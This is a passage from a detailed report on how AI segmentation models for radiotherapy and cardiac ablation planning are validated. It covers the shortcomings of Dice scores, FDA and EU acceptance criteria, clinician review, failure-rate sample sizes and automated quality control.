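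Dice correlated only weakly with the change in dose. The correlation was −0.11 for the mean dose and −0.13 for the maximum dose, whereas it would be close to −1 if a lower Dice reliably meant a larger change. Dice therefore accounted for less than 2% of the variation, and the 22 other metrics were about as weak. The correlation was stronger for larger organs, such as the brainstem and the eyes, than for the optic nerves and chiasm. The direction of the error relative to the tumour seemed to matter a great deal, and neither Dice nor the usual boundary distances measure it.

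*Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy*, a review, explains why an error's location matters. A small error where the dose falls steeply can substantially change an organ's estimated dose while hardly affecting Dice. A larger error where the dose is uniformly low may barely change that estimate.

Poel and colleagues mention added path length and surface Dice as ways to judge how long an outline will take to correct, but they consider the outcome of treatment more important. Estimating editing time doesn't replace checking the dose, because an outline that takes seconds to correct can be dangerous to the patient and one that takes a long time can be harmless.

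Dice was a better predictor in *Implementation of intelligent All‐in‐one technology in rectal cancer radiotherapy*, where its correlation with the change in dose conformity (how closely the high-dose region fits the target) had an absolute value of 0.63. The result probably differs from Poel's because this study changed the outline of the target itself. The software shapes the dose around the target, so an error in its outline directly affects the dose. An error in a nearby organ's outline affects the plan only if the software would otherwise have sent radiation through that spot.

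Small studies can also give erratic correlations. *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk in Head and Neck Cancer Radiotherapy* found a moderate correlation between Dice and dose difference for the right parotid gland (0.51), but not for the left. The two glands are mirror images, so there is no obvious anatomical reason for this difference.

### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings are unreliable too, so a low correlation between them and Dice doesn't prove that Dice is at fault. In the adult brain tumour experiment, agreement among the specialists had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.34, where 1 is perfect. Each specialist was fairly consistent when rating the same case twice, so much of the disagreement came from different personal standards for what needed correcting.

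Noise in the ratings limits how well any metric can correlate with them. The limit is roughly the square root of the ratings' reliability. If we treat 0.34 as the reliability of one specialist's rating, the limit is about 0.58 for a single specialist and 0.82 for the average of four. Noise therefore explains part of Dice's poor result, but not why the Hausdorff distance did so much better against the same ratings.

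Clinicians can also agree that an outline looks wrong and be mistaken about its effect. Willmann, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the impact of target volume contouring variations*, asked four radiation oncologists and three medical physicists to predict how 54 changes to tumour outlines would affect the dose to nearby organs. The evaluators classed 46% of the harmless changes as "worse". Four changes improved the dose, and the evaluators identified none of them. Pairs of evaluators agreed weakly to moderately, with kappa values from 0.33 to 0.74. A hospital that relied on such judgements alone would spend time correcting outlines that were already good enough.

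Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and accept a mask too easily. The novices in de Jong's study gave higher ratings than the experienced surgeons, and their ratings followed most metrics less closely. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* cites evidence that bias in how clinicians perceive automated outlines significantly affects whether they accept them. It also cites a proposal to counter this bias by showing doctors overlap metrics during review, which would use Dice to check their judgment.

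The outline doctors start from may also influence them. *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy of patients with bladder cancer* notes that observers tend to differ less when they adjust a model's pelvic outlines than when they draw their own, which suggests that they follow the model. In the chest radiotherapy study, junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 51.6% of cases without the model and 13.5% with it. Their outlines improved, so the model probably resolved many of their doubts, but fewer colleagues will now see any plausible-looking errors it makes.

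Raters do notice some errors that average scores don't reflect. Surgeons in de Jong's study complained about moments when a model labelled the airway as the pericardium, the sac around the heart. These errors seemed to lower the ratings, even though they could be too brief to change a clip's average score much. But a mislabelled airway is visible on the screen, whereas a small pulmonary vein missing from an atrial mask leaves only a smooth patch of surface. A reviewer who doesn't trace each vein on the original scan could easily accept the mask.

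## What do regulators accept as evidence?

Regulators accept average Dice scores as part of the evidence for segmentation software, and the FDA has cleared products whose minimum acceptable score for small organs was 0.50. One defence of such low minimums is that a clinician must check every outline before using it.

### Clearance in the United States

Most segmentation software reaches American hospitals through 510(k) clearance. Before selling a product, the manufacturer notifies the FDA and argues that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a product already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. The new product may use different technology if it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness.

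The FDA can accept a device as equivalent to its predicate despite a fairly large difference between them. GE HealthCare's MR Contour DL outlines 37 organs on MRI scans for radiotherapy planning, whereas its predicate outlines organs on CT scans. In the summary that the FDA (2025) published, GE argues that the change from CT to MRI raises no safety or effectiveness issues, and the FDA cleared the product.

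The FDA makes only limited claims in its clearance letters. Its July 2026 letter to Varian Medical Systems lets the company market AI Contouring, another radiotherapy program, for the uses stated in an enclosure (FDA, 2026). The FDA also reminds Varian of a regulation, "Misbranding by reference to premarket notification", that forbids companies to present clearance as official approval. A hospital that treats "FDA-cleared" as a certificate of accuracy therefore reads more into the phrase than the manufacturer may legally claim.

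The evidence appears in a summary that the manufacturer writes and the FDA publishes, so the test results below are the manufacturers' own.

### Four sets of acceptance criteria

Two other radiotherapy products, Seg Pro V3 from the Taiwanese company Ever Fortune.AI and Contour ProtégéAI+ from MIM Software, are useful comparisons. The FDA published its summary of Seg Pro V3 in 2026. Its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists Contour ProtégéAI+ as K250035, and the regulatory consultancy Innolitics reproduces the FDA documents for that product on its page *Contour ProtégéAI+*.

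| Product | Dice | Surface distance | Clinicians' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR Contour DL | At least 0.80, 0.65 or 0.50 for large, medium or small organs | HD95 compared with the predicate's | Mean of at least 3 out of 5 |
| Seg Pro V3 | Mean significantly above 0.80, 0.65 or 0.50 | HD95 reported, no threshold | No threshold |
| Contour ProtégéAI+ | Non-inferior to an older program | Average distance non-inferior to the older program | Mean of at least 2 out of 3 |
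| AI Contouring (CT) | Non-inferior to an earlier product | Average distance non-inferior to the earlier product | Mean of at least 3 out of 4 |

"Non-inferior" means that the new product is worse by no more than a margin chosen in advance.

MR Contour DL and Seg Pro V3 have the same three Dice thresholds, probably because of precedent. Both summaries cite a version of a competitor, Radformation's AutoContour, as a reference device. According to Innolitics, AutoContour's criteria also vary with organ size.

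These thresholds allow large errors. A mask that lies entirely inside the reference misses a third of the organ at a Dice of 0.80, just over half at 0.65, and two thirds at 0.50. The example atrium with no vein stubs and a valve plane 5 mm out of place scored 0.936, so it would pass even the strictest threshold.

It isn't clear that a left atrium would count as large. Seg Pro V3's summary puts single lobes of the lung, which are several times the size of a left atrium, in the medium group, with a threshold of 0.65. The same group includes the hippocampus, a brain structure of a few millilitres.

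Both products scored well above most of their thresholds. Seg Pro V3's mean Dice was 0.90 for large structures, 0.86 for medium ones and 0.73 for small ones. A manufacturer could often have submitted much worse results and still met the thresholds.

### How the thresholds work in practice

GE tested MR Contour DL on 105 scans and had three radiation oncologists rate its outlines on 70 of them. These six organs show how differently the measures can behave:

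| Organ | Dice threshold | Mean Dice | Mean HD95 | Mean rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 0.80 | 0.988 | 1.8 mm | 3.7 |
| Bowel bag | 0.80 | 0.903 | 13.3 mm | 3.3 |
| Prostate | 0.65 | 0.830 | 5.6 mm | 3.0 |
| Rectum | 0.65 | 0.796 | 19.8 mm | 3.6 |
| Left lacrimal gland | 0.50 | 0.674 | 4.2 mm | 4.0 |
| Urethra | 0.50 | 0.358 | 9.5 mm | 3.4 |

(The bowel bag is the region of the abdomen that contains the loops of bowel, and the lacrimal glands produce tears.)

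Of the 37 organs, only the urethra missed its Dice threshold by a wide margin. The FDA still cleared the product with the urethra included. GE doesn't explain the exception in its summary, but one possible reason is that the oncologists rated the urethra higher than the prostate. The prostate scored 3, the minimum needed to pass, which GE's scale defines as "good (some correction is needed)".

The distance criterion was easier to pass with fewer test patients. GE called an organ's HD95 "equivalent" if the predicate's mean fell within the 95% confidence interval of the new product's mean. Suppose the predicate's mean is 4 mm and the new product's is 6 mm. If the confidence interval is 5 to 7 mm, the new product counts as worse. With fewer patients, the interval might widen to 3.5 to 8.5 mm, and the same means would count as equivalent.

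By this rule, 24 of the 28 organs with a comparison were improved or equivalent. Another nine organs had no predicate figure, including the rectum and the bowel bag, which had the two largest distances of all. The predicate also works only on CT, so its distances must come from different scans than MR Contour DL's.

Ever Fortune.AI used a stricter statistical rule for Dice. For each group of structures, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the mean had to exceed the threshold, which is harder with a small test set. But because the rule concerns the mean, a model could still pass after failing completely on one patient. Seg Pro V3 had a mean Dice of 0.90 for the left upper arm bone in 32 patients, with a standard deviation of 0.18, compared with 0.08 for the right one. If a model scored 0.93 in 31 patients and 0 in the last, its mean would also be 0.90 and its standard deviation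 about 0.16. The lower limit would be about 0.84, above the 0.80 threshold. We can't tell whether Seg Pro V3 failed completely on one left arm.

The FDA summary also reports mean Dice but median HD95. The overall median of 2.6 mm would hardly change if a few patients had very large errors.

### Comparisons with an older product

The main criteria for the other two products compared the Dice score for each structure with an older product's score instead of a fixed threshold. This avoids having to decide what Dice score is good enough for a pituitary gland, because the older product's score already reflects how small the gland is.

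The result depends on how well the older product performs. Contour ProtégéAI+ had to match MIM Maestro, an atlas-based program whose 510(k) submission dates from 2007. A modern neural network should be able to match that program without being good enough for every use.

Varian doesn't state its margin, but its results suggest a range. One group of lymph nodes passed although the lower confidence limit for Dice was about 0.08 below the earlier product's mean. The right coronary artery failed with a limit 0.14 below. If the margin was the same for every structure, it was between these two figures. Leaving out all four vein stubs lowers Dice by only 0.037 in the example atrium, so an updated atrial model could omit them and still pass. If each new product is compared with the one before it, small permitted losses can also add up over several generations.

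For CT organs, the FDA summary says a structure needs to pass only two of three tests: Dice, average surface distance and clinicians' ratings. Contour ProtégéAI+ followed the same criteria as its predicate, and Innolitics quotes the two-out-of-three rule for that predicate.

This rule has a weakness when applied to the left atrium, because Dice and average surface distance largely duplicate each other there. A model that left out one vein in every patient would probably pass both tests and so qualify under the rule, even if every clinician rated it unusable.

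The rule had the opposite effect for the right coronary artery. Its mean Dice was 0.27, against 0.38 for the earlier product, but it passed on distance with an average of 4.6 mm, so its inclusion depended on the clinicians' rating. Varian's summary gives no ratings for individual structures, so readers cannot check how the clinicians rated this one.

MIM Software also measured added path length, but summed it over all the structures in a model, so less work on one structure could mask extra work on another.

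Some manufacturers also use a surface measure. Innolitics' *Contour+ (MVision AI Segmentation)* describes a cleared product tested with both Dice and surface Dice at a 2 mm tolerance. For the atrium, adding surface Dice would help little unless the developer scored the veins separately.

### The left atrium in two cleared products

AI Contouring outlines the left atrium on CT using unchanged algorithms from an earlier radiotherapy product, syngo.via RT Image Suite. The FDA summary gives the earlier product's Dice score for the left atrium as 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.048. A mask that lies entirely inside the reference scores 0.86 when it misses about a quarter of the reference volume.

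Elsewhere in the same summary, the left atrium has a Dice of 0.98 or 0.99 in robustness tests, in which Varian varied the resolution or contrast of the scans. These scores almost certainly measure how much the program's mask changed, not how well it matched an expert's. The optic chiasm scored 0.82 for robustness to resolution, although the earlier product's accuracy there was only 0.37. A program could therefore get a perfect robustness score while leaving out the same pulmonary vein every time.

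The summary lists the left atrium as a single structure, with no separate results for the pulmonary veins, their ostia or the mitral valve plane. This is reasonable for the stated purpose, because a radiotherapy planner mainly needs to know how much radiation the chamber receives. But the clearance covers only that kind of planning. It is not evidence that the program can measure a vein for an ablation, and the summary contains no such claim.

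Published evidence isn't necessarily more detailed for software used to plan surgery. Intuitive Surgical's IRISeg outlines the kidney and its blood vessels on CT for planning operations. It was cleared in December 2025. In the summary published by the FDA (2025), Intuitive reports that all tests met their acceptance criteria but gives no numerical criterion for accuracy. The company had tested the algorithm for an earlier clearance and hadn't changed it since.

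### Thresholds without a clinical basis

The FDA acknowledges that thresholds like 0.80 have little clinical basis. In its 2026 description of the SegAgree tool, the FDA wrote that clinically meaningful cut-offs for metrics such as Dice "are lacking", which makes objective targets hard to define.

That statement doesn't contradict the clearances. A threshold can help decide whether a product performs about as well as others on the market, even if nobody has shown that patients are safe above it and at risk below it. But meeting the threshold doesn't prove that the product is fit for a clinical use.

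The FDA has also recommended tests that go well beyond an average in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft it issued for comment that January. The draft is marked "Not for Implementation", and even final guidance of this kind is a recommendation that manufacturers may meet in another way.

Under the draft, manufacturers should set the study design, analysis and acceptance criteria before testing, and should not adjust the model after seeing the results. For diagnostic devices, the draft says that an average without a confidence interval is generally unacceptable as the main evidence, and that the device and its comparator should be tested on the same patients. GE compared its device's HD95 on MRI with that of a predicate that works only on CT, which would not meet the same-patient standard.

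The draft also recommends separate results by subgroup, because good performance in some groups of patients can hide poor performance in others. The manufacturers discussed here tested several subgroups. Varian compared Dice by scanner manufacturer, slice thickness and sex and found no notable differences. For an atrial model, the same reasoning would support separate results for patients with unusual vein anatomy. It applies equally to parts of an organ, although the draft discusses groups of patients.

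Two of its other recommendations address problems that an average Dice can conceal:

- If software rejects poor-quality scans before processing them, the manufacturer should report how many it rejects and recalculate the results as if the model had failed on all of them.
- If the test set includes several scans from the same patient, the confidence interval should account for this, because treating them as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

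For continuous measurements, the draft mentions Bland–Altman analysis, which produces limits of agreement like those in Fan's study. A manufacturer that wants to sell atrial volume as a measurement would therefore have good reason to test the volumes directly, in millilitres.

Clearance can also cover versions of a model that don't exist yet. The FDA summary for Seg Pro V3 includes a predetermined change control plan, which lets the company, Ever Fortune.AI, retrain the model on new clinical data within agreed limits. Each new version has to pass tests set out in advance, using measures such as Dice. Retraining could raise the mean Dice while making the segmentation of one organ worse, as in Wang's experiment. The plan also includes subgroup tests, clinical monitoring and a way to return to an earlier version, which should catch some of these losses.

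### The rules in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021, although transitional rules let some older products stay on sale until as late as the end of 2028. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher. Before putting the CE mark on a product in these classes, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks whether devices meet the law.

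The regulation requires the manufacturer to state the device's intended purpose, and to specify and justify the level of clinical evidence that purpose needs. It doesn't set a minimum Dice score. A device with a measuring function must be accurate enough for its purpose, and the manufacturer must state the limits of its accuracy. For software that reports atrial volume or the diameter of a vein, that means giving an error in millilitres or millimetres, which can't be calculated from a Dice score alone.

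In principle, this comes closer than a 510(k) comparison to certifying a product for a named use. In practice, that depends on what the manufacturer claims and how strictly the notified body examines the evidence. A claim to provide only "initial outlines for review" requires much less evidence than a claim to measure vein openings for ablation.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for manufacturers. It classes an AI system in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device, as it does for most segmentation software. The manufacturer must test the system against metrics and thresholds that it defined in advance to suit the intended purpose, and must state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and stay aware of their tendency to trust its output too much.

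As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as adopted applies them from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as 2 August 2028. The Act doesn't set a minimum Dice score either, so an average score would remain acceptable only as far as the manufacturer can show that it suits the purpose.

### The defence that a clinician reviews every outline

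All the American products discussed here depend on human review. The FDA documents for Seg Pro V3 state that clinicians must not use its output without review. Those for IRISeg require the user to update the algorithm's first estimate with manual tools. The FDA documents also make clinicians responsible for all final decisions about the patient.

There is a serious case for low thresholds when a product only provides a first draft. A mask that needs correcting can still be useful, as long as correcting it takes less time than drawing it from scratch. This explains why GE accepted an average rating of "some correction is needed". An outline is also easier to check than many other AI outputs, because the clinician can lay it over the scan.

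The defence works only if clinicians notice the errors. GE's oncologists rated outlines, and Varian and MIM Software also collected ratings. A rating records a reviewer's opinion of an outline, not how many errors the reviewer missed. The summaries for MR Contour DL, Seg Pro V3 and AI Contouring don't report how accurate the outlines were after clinicians corrected them.

The FDA draft recognises this gap and distinguishes a model's standalone performance from that of the "human-AI team". It says that reader studies, which compare clinicians' work with and without the device, typically provide the main evidence for imaging devices that aid clinical decisions. The draft also warns that users may be unable to verify an AI device's output easily and independently. That concern is weaker for an outline than for a predicted risk of stroke, but it still matters for a small vein that the clinician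 would have to find without help.

In Fan's study, 31 of 137 patients had vein failures in their masks. If clinicians in routine practice caught 90% of such errors, about three patients would still have a faulty mask; if they caught 70%, about nine would. None of the studies discussed here measured how often clinicians catch errors in atrial masks, and Fan's specialists were grading the results, so they probably looked more carefully than a busy clinician would. A second clinician may not catch the remaining errors either, since junior doctors in the chest radiotherapy study sought far fewer second opinions when they had the model's help.

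Review is also more reliable for some uses than for others. A cardiologist planning an ablation has to look closely at the veins anyway, but someone who reads an atrial volume of 112 mL in a report may never see the mask. If the valve plane was placed 5 mm too far into the chamber and the true volume was 117 mL, the reported 112 mL would still look plausible.

Human review can therefore justify clearing a model whose errors are easy to see and correct. But an error's location largely determines whether a reviewer will see it, so the evaluation still has to consider where the errors are. A manufacturer that relies on review to make its product safe should also test the review by measuring the errors that remain in masks clinicians have approved.

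## What evidence would be enough?

A cardiologist planning pulmonary vein isolation uses an atrial model's mask to see how many veins there are, where each one opens and how wide the opening is. A developer who claims that the model is fit for this planning therefore has to test whether its masks show these features accurately. Dice can serve as a first check, but the developer has to choose the other measurements based on the clinical task.

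### Choosing metrics from the clinical problem

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) describes a general procedure for choosing metrics, which 73 experts developed over two and a half years of workshops and surveys. The user first describes the problem as a list of properties, called a problem fingerprint, then follows flowcharts from those properties to suitable metrics. In the final vote, no more than 7% of the experts disagreed with any of the flowcharts. This shows consensus but doesn't prove that the recommended metrics are the best ones, and the team acknowledges that there is no known right answer to test them against.

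For ablation planning, the main steps for the left atrium as a whole would be:

| Question | Answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| What type of problem is it? | Labelling every voxel of one chamber | Follow the path for semantic segmentation |
| Is the structure consistently small compared with the voxels? | No | Use an overlap metric |
| Is it tubular, or is one direction of error worse? | Not for the chamber as a whole | Choose Dice |
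| Do exact boundaries matter? | Yes | Add a boundary metric |
| Should the score allow for imprecise references? | Yes, because experts disagree at the openings | Choose normalised surface distance (NSD) |
| Does the volume matter in itself? | Not much for this use | No volume metric |
| Could the model return an empty mask? | Yes | Give that patient the worst possible score |

Adding NSD is often worthwhile. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) shows a good and a bad outline of a gallbladder that both have a Dice of 0.82 but differ in NSD. For the atrium, though, adding NSD isn't enough. The example mask with a missing vein scores 0.991 on Dice and 0.97 on NSD at 2 mm, so a developer could follow every step in the table and still overlook the missing vein.

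The mistake is in the first row. Maier-Hein and colleagues advise treating several structures of the same type as separate objects, which they call instance segmentation. For the pulmonary veins, this means checking whether the model found each one and then scoring the outlines of those it found. Treating the veins separately also prevents the program from measuring the distance from one vein's surface to its neighbour's.

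The developer then needs a rule for deciding when a vein counts as found. A common rule requires an intersection over union above 0.5. If the model labels a 10 mm stretch of the correct vein but places it 6 mm too far along, the intersection over union is only 0.25 and the vein counts as missed. Maier-Hein and colleagues suggest a lower threshold when objects vary in size, which seems sensible here too, because the developer can measure the 6 mm error separately.

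The mitral valve plane is a surface, so it doesn't fit any of the standard categories. The procedure lets users add metrics for such cases, but they have to design these themselves.

Guidance alone doesn't seem to have changed reporting much. *Metrics or Mirage?* (2026) audited 27 papers on models that outline polyps in colonoscopy images. Twenty-five reported no surface distance, including some whose main claimed advantage was better edges. The same pattern appeared in papers published well after the guidance came out.

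### A test plan for ablation planning

The following plan is for masks that guide pulmonary vein isolation. Before the test, at least two experts agree on where the mask should cut off the veins and on the smallest vein that counts. They then mark the valve plane and label each vein separately. The developer tests the complete software, including any clean-up step.

The first step is to use Dice to screen for gross failures. If a patient's atrium measures 100 mL and the mask has a Dice score of at least 0.85, the mask's volume must lie between 74 and 135 mL. This rules out a mask that has collapsed or leaked far into the ventricle.

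To test the valve plane, the program starts from points spread evenly over the expert's plane and measures the distance h from each point to the model's surface, at right angles to the plane. Distances towards the ventricle are positive and distances into the atrium are negative. With x and y as a point's coordinates from the centre of the valve, the program finds the best fit to:

h = s + ax + by

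Here s is the offset in millimetres, and the tilt is the angle whose tangent is √(a² + b²). This works even if the model has no valve label and draws a rounded end. In the example atrium, a cap that bulges 5 mm into the ventricle has an offset of about +2.6 mm and no tilt. A flat plane in the right place but tilted by 10° has an offset of 0 and a Dice of 0.993, although opposite edges of the valve opening are about 3 mm out of place.

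The developer should report both the average offset and its spread. A model that puts the plane 5 mm too far outward in half the patients and 5 mm too far inward in the rest has an average offset of zero.

For the veins, the program compares the model's list with the experts' list and counts the veins that the model missed, merged or falsely detected. These results should be reported per patient, because a model that finds each vein 98% of the time finds all four in only 92% of patients, if its misses are independent. For each vein the model found, the program measures the distance along the vein between the model's cut and the expert's, and compares the diameters of the two ostia.

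Finally, the developer defines a failed case before seeing any results. Here a patient counts as a failure if the software returns no mask or the mask breaks any one of these limits, all of which are illustrative:

| Check | Limit for each patient | Evidence that would set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dice for the whole atrium | At least 0.85 | Dice between experts on the same scans |
| Valve plane | Offset within 8 mm, tilt within 15° | Differences between experts' planes, and how close to the valve the cardiologist will burn |
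| Veins | None missed, invented or merged | Agreement on the smallest vein that needs treatment |
| Position of each ostium | Within 6 mm along the vein | Differences between experts' cuts, and plans made from deliberately moved cuts |
| Diameter of each ostium | Within 3 mm | The size of error that changes the choice of catheter |

These limits reverse the Dice ranking of the example masks. The mask whose boundary is 1 mm too far inward everywhere passes, because its veins are only about 2 mm too narrow, but the mask with a missing vein fails. The mask with the valve plane 5 mm out of place also passes, because pulmonary vein isolation takes place at the other end of the chamber. A plan for measuring volume would need a much tighter limit on the valve plane's position.

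The diameter limit may be too strict. In Fan's study, about 95% of the differences in vein diameter were within 3 mm. If the errors in a patient's four veins were independent, about 19% of patients would have at least one vein outside the limit. Relaxing the limit until the model passes would defeat the purpose of the test. A better way to set the limit is to ask cardiologists to plan treatment from expert masks and from deliberately altered copies, without telling them which is which. The limit should be below the smallest error that changes the plans by more than they differ when a cardiologist plans twice from the same mask. Data linking such errors to the return of arrhythmia would be stronger evidence, but would take years to collect.

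Esmaeili, Borges and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for clinically driven interactive segmentation evaluation*, tested programs that a user corrects with repeated clicks, and also report the share of scans that never reached a preset Dice target. The target was the lower-quartile score of a standard automatic model, so the study shows how to report failures but not how much accuracy patients need.

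If clinicians will correct the masks before using them, the developer should run the test on both the original and the corrected masks.

### How many patients the test needs

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the patients are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

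Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3 divided by n. The table also gives the bound when one patient fails:

| Patients tested | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Even a perfect result on 20 patients, a common size for an atrial test set, is compatible with a model that fails in one patient out of eight. To show that the failure rate is below 5%, a developer must test 59 patients with no failures, 93 with one failure, or 124 with two.

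An average score is also less precise than most papers suggest. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) studied the scores of 19 models on 12 segmentation tasks. They drew thousands of test sets of different sizes from smoothed versions of those scores and computed confidence intervals. For mean Dice, a typical model needed about 250 cases for an interval 0.05 wide. The segmentation papers at a major 2023 conference used a median of 62 cases. A missing vein lowers Dice by only 0.009 in the example atrium, so even 250 cases would often be too few to detect it by comparing averages.

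The intervals can also be wrong. André and colleagues found that intervals for mean Dice usually went wrong when a model had a few extremely poor results. A small test set may contain none of those cases, which makes the interval too narrow. Intervals for average surface distance needed about 75 cases to be reasonably reliable, compared with about 25 for Dice, because a few very large distances can dominate the mean.

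Counting failures takes more test cases than averaging scores, because a pass or fail contains less information than a score. In the same study, an interval 0.1 wide took about 50 cases for segmentation scores and about 250 for classification, where each case is either right or wrong. Developers also need to choose the right method for calculating the interval. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test patients, gives an interval of 0% to 0% if no patient failed. The bounds in the table come from the exact binomial method. André and colleagues found that this method tends to give wider intervals than necessary, but erring in that direction is reasonable for a safety claim.

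All these calculations assume independent cases. Three scans of one patient don't count as three patients, and neither do four veins from one heart.

### Unusual veins and other hospitals

A random sample contains few patients with unusual anatomy. The two left pulmonary veins shared an opening in 6 of the 130 hearts in Klimek-Piotrowska's autopsy study, or 4.6%. At that rate, a random sample of 50 patients has a 9% chance of including nobody with a shared opening, so a model that always failed on such patients could still get a perfect result. Finding 50 of them by random sampling would take about 1,080 scans.

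It is much more efficient to seek out patients with a shared opening, test them as a separate group, and weight each group's results by its share of all patients. Suppose a model fails in 30% of patients with a shared opening, who make up 4.6% of all patients, and in 2% of the others. The overall failure rate is 0.954 × 2% + 0.046 × 30%, or about 3.3%. The developer should report both the 3.3% and the 30%, because a cardiologist who sees a shared opening on the scan needs to know not to rely on the mask.

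The failure rate also needs a separate bound for each hospital, because models that score alike at one hospital can differ greatly at another. If a developer tests 50 patients at each of three new hospitals and none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.0% for all 150 patients but still 5.8% for each hospital. Three hospitals are also a small sample. If we treat them as randomly chosen, success at all three is compatible with the model having trouble at up to 63% of hospitals.

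A developer can't realistically test a model at hundreds of hospitals before release. It is more practical to choose a few that differ in scanner, slice spacing and patients, require the model to pass at each, and have every new hospital run a small local test before relying on the software. Even testing at a few varied hospitals would improve on common practice in some fields. The polyp audit *Metrics or Mirage?* found that only one of 27 papers had tested its model on data from unseen centres.

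### Predicting the score of a new mask

In routine use there is no expert mask to compare with the model's. Reverse classification accuracy is a well-known way to estimate a mask's quality without one. It treats the model's new mask as correct and uses it as the only example for segmenting older scans that do have expert masks. If the resulting masks closely match the expert masks on at least some of those scans, the new mask is probably good.

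*Automated Quality Control in Image Segmentation* (2019) applied this method to heart MRI from the UK Biobank, a large health study, where checking every mask by eye would be impractical. In the first experiment, with 400 masks of varying quality, the method predicted Dice for the separate parts of the heart with an average error of 0.02 to 0.04. It classified whole-heart masks as good or poor, using a Dice cut-off of 0.70, with 99% accuracy. But its predictions of the Hausdorff distance were off by an average of 13 to 17 mm. The Dice and Hausdorff errors are both larger than the change a missing vein makes in the example atrium, so neither prediction was precise enough to reveal a missing vein.

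The results were different for 900 masks from a neural network:

| Structure | Average error in predicted Dice | Good or poor by Dice, share correct | Good or poor by surface distance, share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole heart | 0.09 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Left ventricular cavity | 0.08 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Left ventricular muscle | 0.27 | 5.1% | 100% |
| Right ventricular cavity | 0.15 | 90.1% | 99.7% |

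The 5.1% figure in *Automated Quality Control in Image Segmentation* probably means that nearly all the muscle masks were good and the method wrongly labelled most of them as poor, since Dice penalises errors in thin layers heavily. Using a mean surface distance of 2 mm as the cut-off avoided the problem. But if nearly all the masks were good, a check that labelled every mask as good would also have scored close to 100%, so the last column is weak evidence of how well the method detects failures.

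Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. According to *Real-time Prediction of Segmentation Quality* (2018), reverse classification took about 11 minutes per scan, but a neural network trained to predict the score directly could do so in milliseconds. In *ConfIC-RCA*, Cosarinsky, Billot and colleagues (2025) kept reverse classification but used models that can learn a new task from a single example, which reduced the time to under a second per image.

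Cosarinsky's team also used conformal prediction to add a range to each predicted Dice score. The program predicts scores for a set of calibration images with expert masks and records how far each true score falls outside its initial range. It then widens the range for new images by an amount that would have covered about 90% of the calibration images. With 99 calibration images, that amount is the 90th smallest recorded value. The method needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed, but it requires the new images to come from the same population as the calibration images.

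That requirement often fails in practice. Across ten datasets, the three versions of the method covered the true Dice in 82% to 96% of cases, against a target of 90%. Cosarinsky and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to differences between the calibration and test images, and they reached 90% in controlled experiments without such differences. A new scanner could therefore make both the masks and the warnings less reliable. The team also tested the method on masks from partly trained networks, which ranged from poor to good and so were easier to tell apart than atrial masks that all score above 0.90.

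### Finding the error within the mask

Even a correct prediction of Dice wouldn't show the cardiologist where to look for errors. Uncertainty estimates can help, for example by marking where several models disagree. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) combined three programs that outline the hippocampus and found that their overall uncertainty could reveal silent failures, which are bad masks produced without any warning. It also warns that false alarms create extra work. It cites a quality-control network for fetal brain scans that caught 74% of failures, with 55% of its alarms correct. For every 100 bad masks, such a system would miss 26 and raise about 60 false alarms.

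Uncertainty also tends to be highest along the edge of the model's own mask. If every model leaves out the same vein, comparing their masks won't reveal the omission. Some conformal methods have a similar limitation. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) describes one that adds a margin of equal width around the whole mask. To include a missing 10 mm vein stub, the margin would have to be 10 mm wide everywhere, which would enlarge the example atrium from 100 mL to about 245 mL.

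In *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026) address the problem of location by training a second network to predict which pixels of a mask are wrong and highlight them for a reviewer. They calibrate how much the network highlights, aiming to miss no more than 20% of the wrong pixels on average.

When given a single target for the whole image, the system met it but still missed 32% of the errors away from the mask's edge in skin lesion photographs and 36% in breast ultrasound. Most wrong pixels lie close to the edge, so the system could meet its target mainly by highlighting those. An aggregate Dice score has the same fault. A missing vein would mostly lie away from the edge, where a reviewer who follows the outline is least likely to notice it.

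Setting separate targets for the edge and the rest of the image reduced the missed share away from the edge to 19% and 21%. It also gave the reviewer more to check, as the average highlighted area grew by 1.6 percentage points to 11% of the image for skin lesions, and by 4.9 points to 20% for ultrasound. On skin images from another source, the system's error rates exceeded both targets until the team recalibrated it with 100 local images. The experiments used flat images and lesions, so they don't show how well the method would find veins in a three-dimensional scan. An atrial version could set separate targets for the valve and each vein if enough calibration patients had errors in each region.

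A much simpler check would be to count the veins in the segmentation and flag the scan for the cardiologist to review if there are fewer than four. This would catch a missing main vein in a patient with the usual four, regardless of the Dice score. But it would raise a false alarm when two veins share an opening, and it would not detect the omission of a fifth vein, so it could supplement the other checks but not replace them.

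### Monitoring after release

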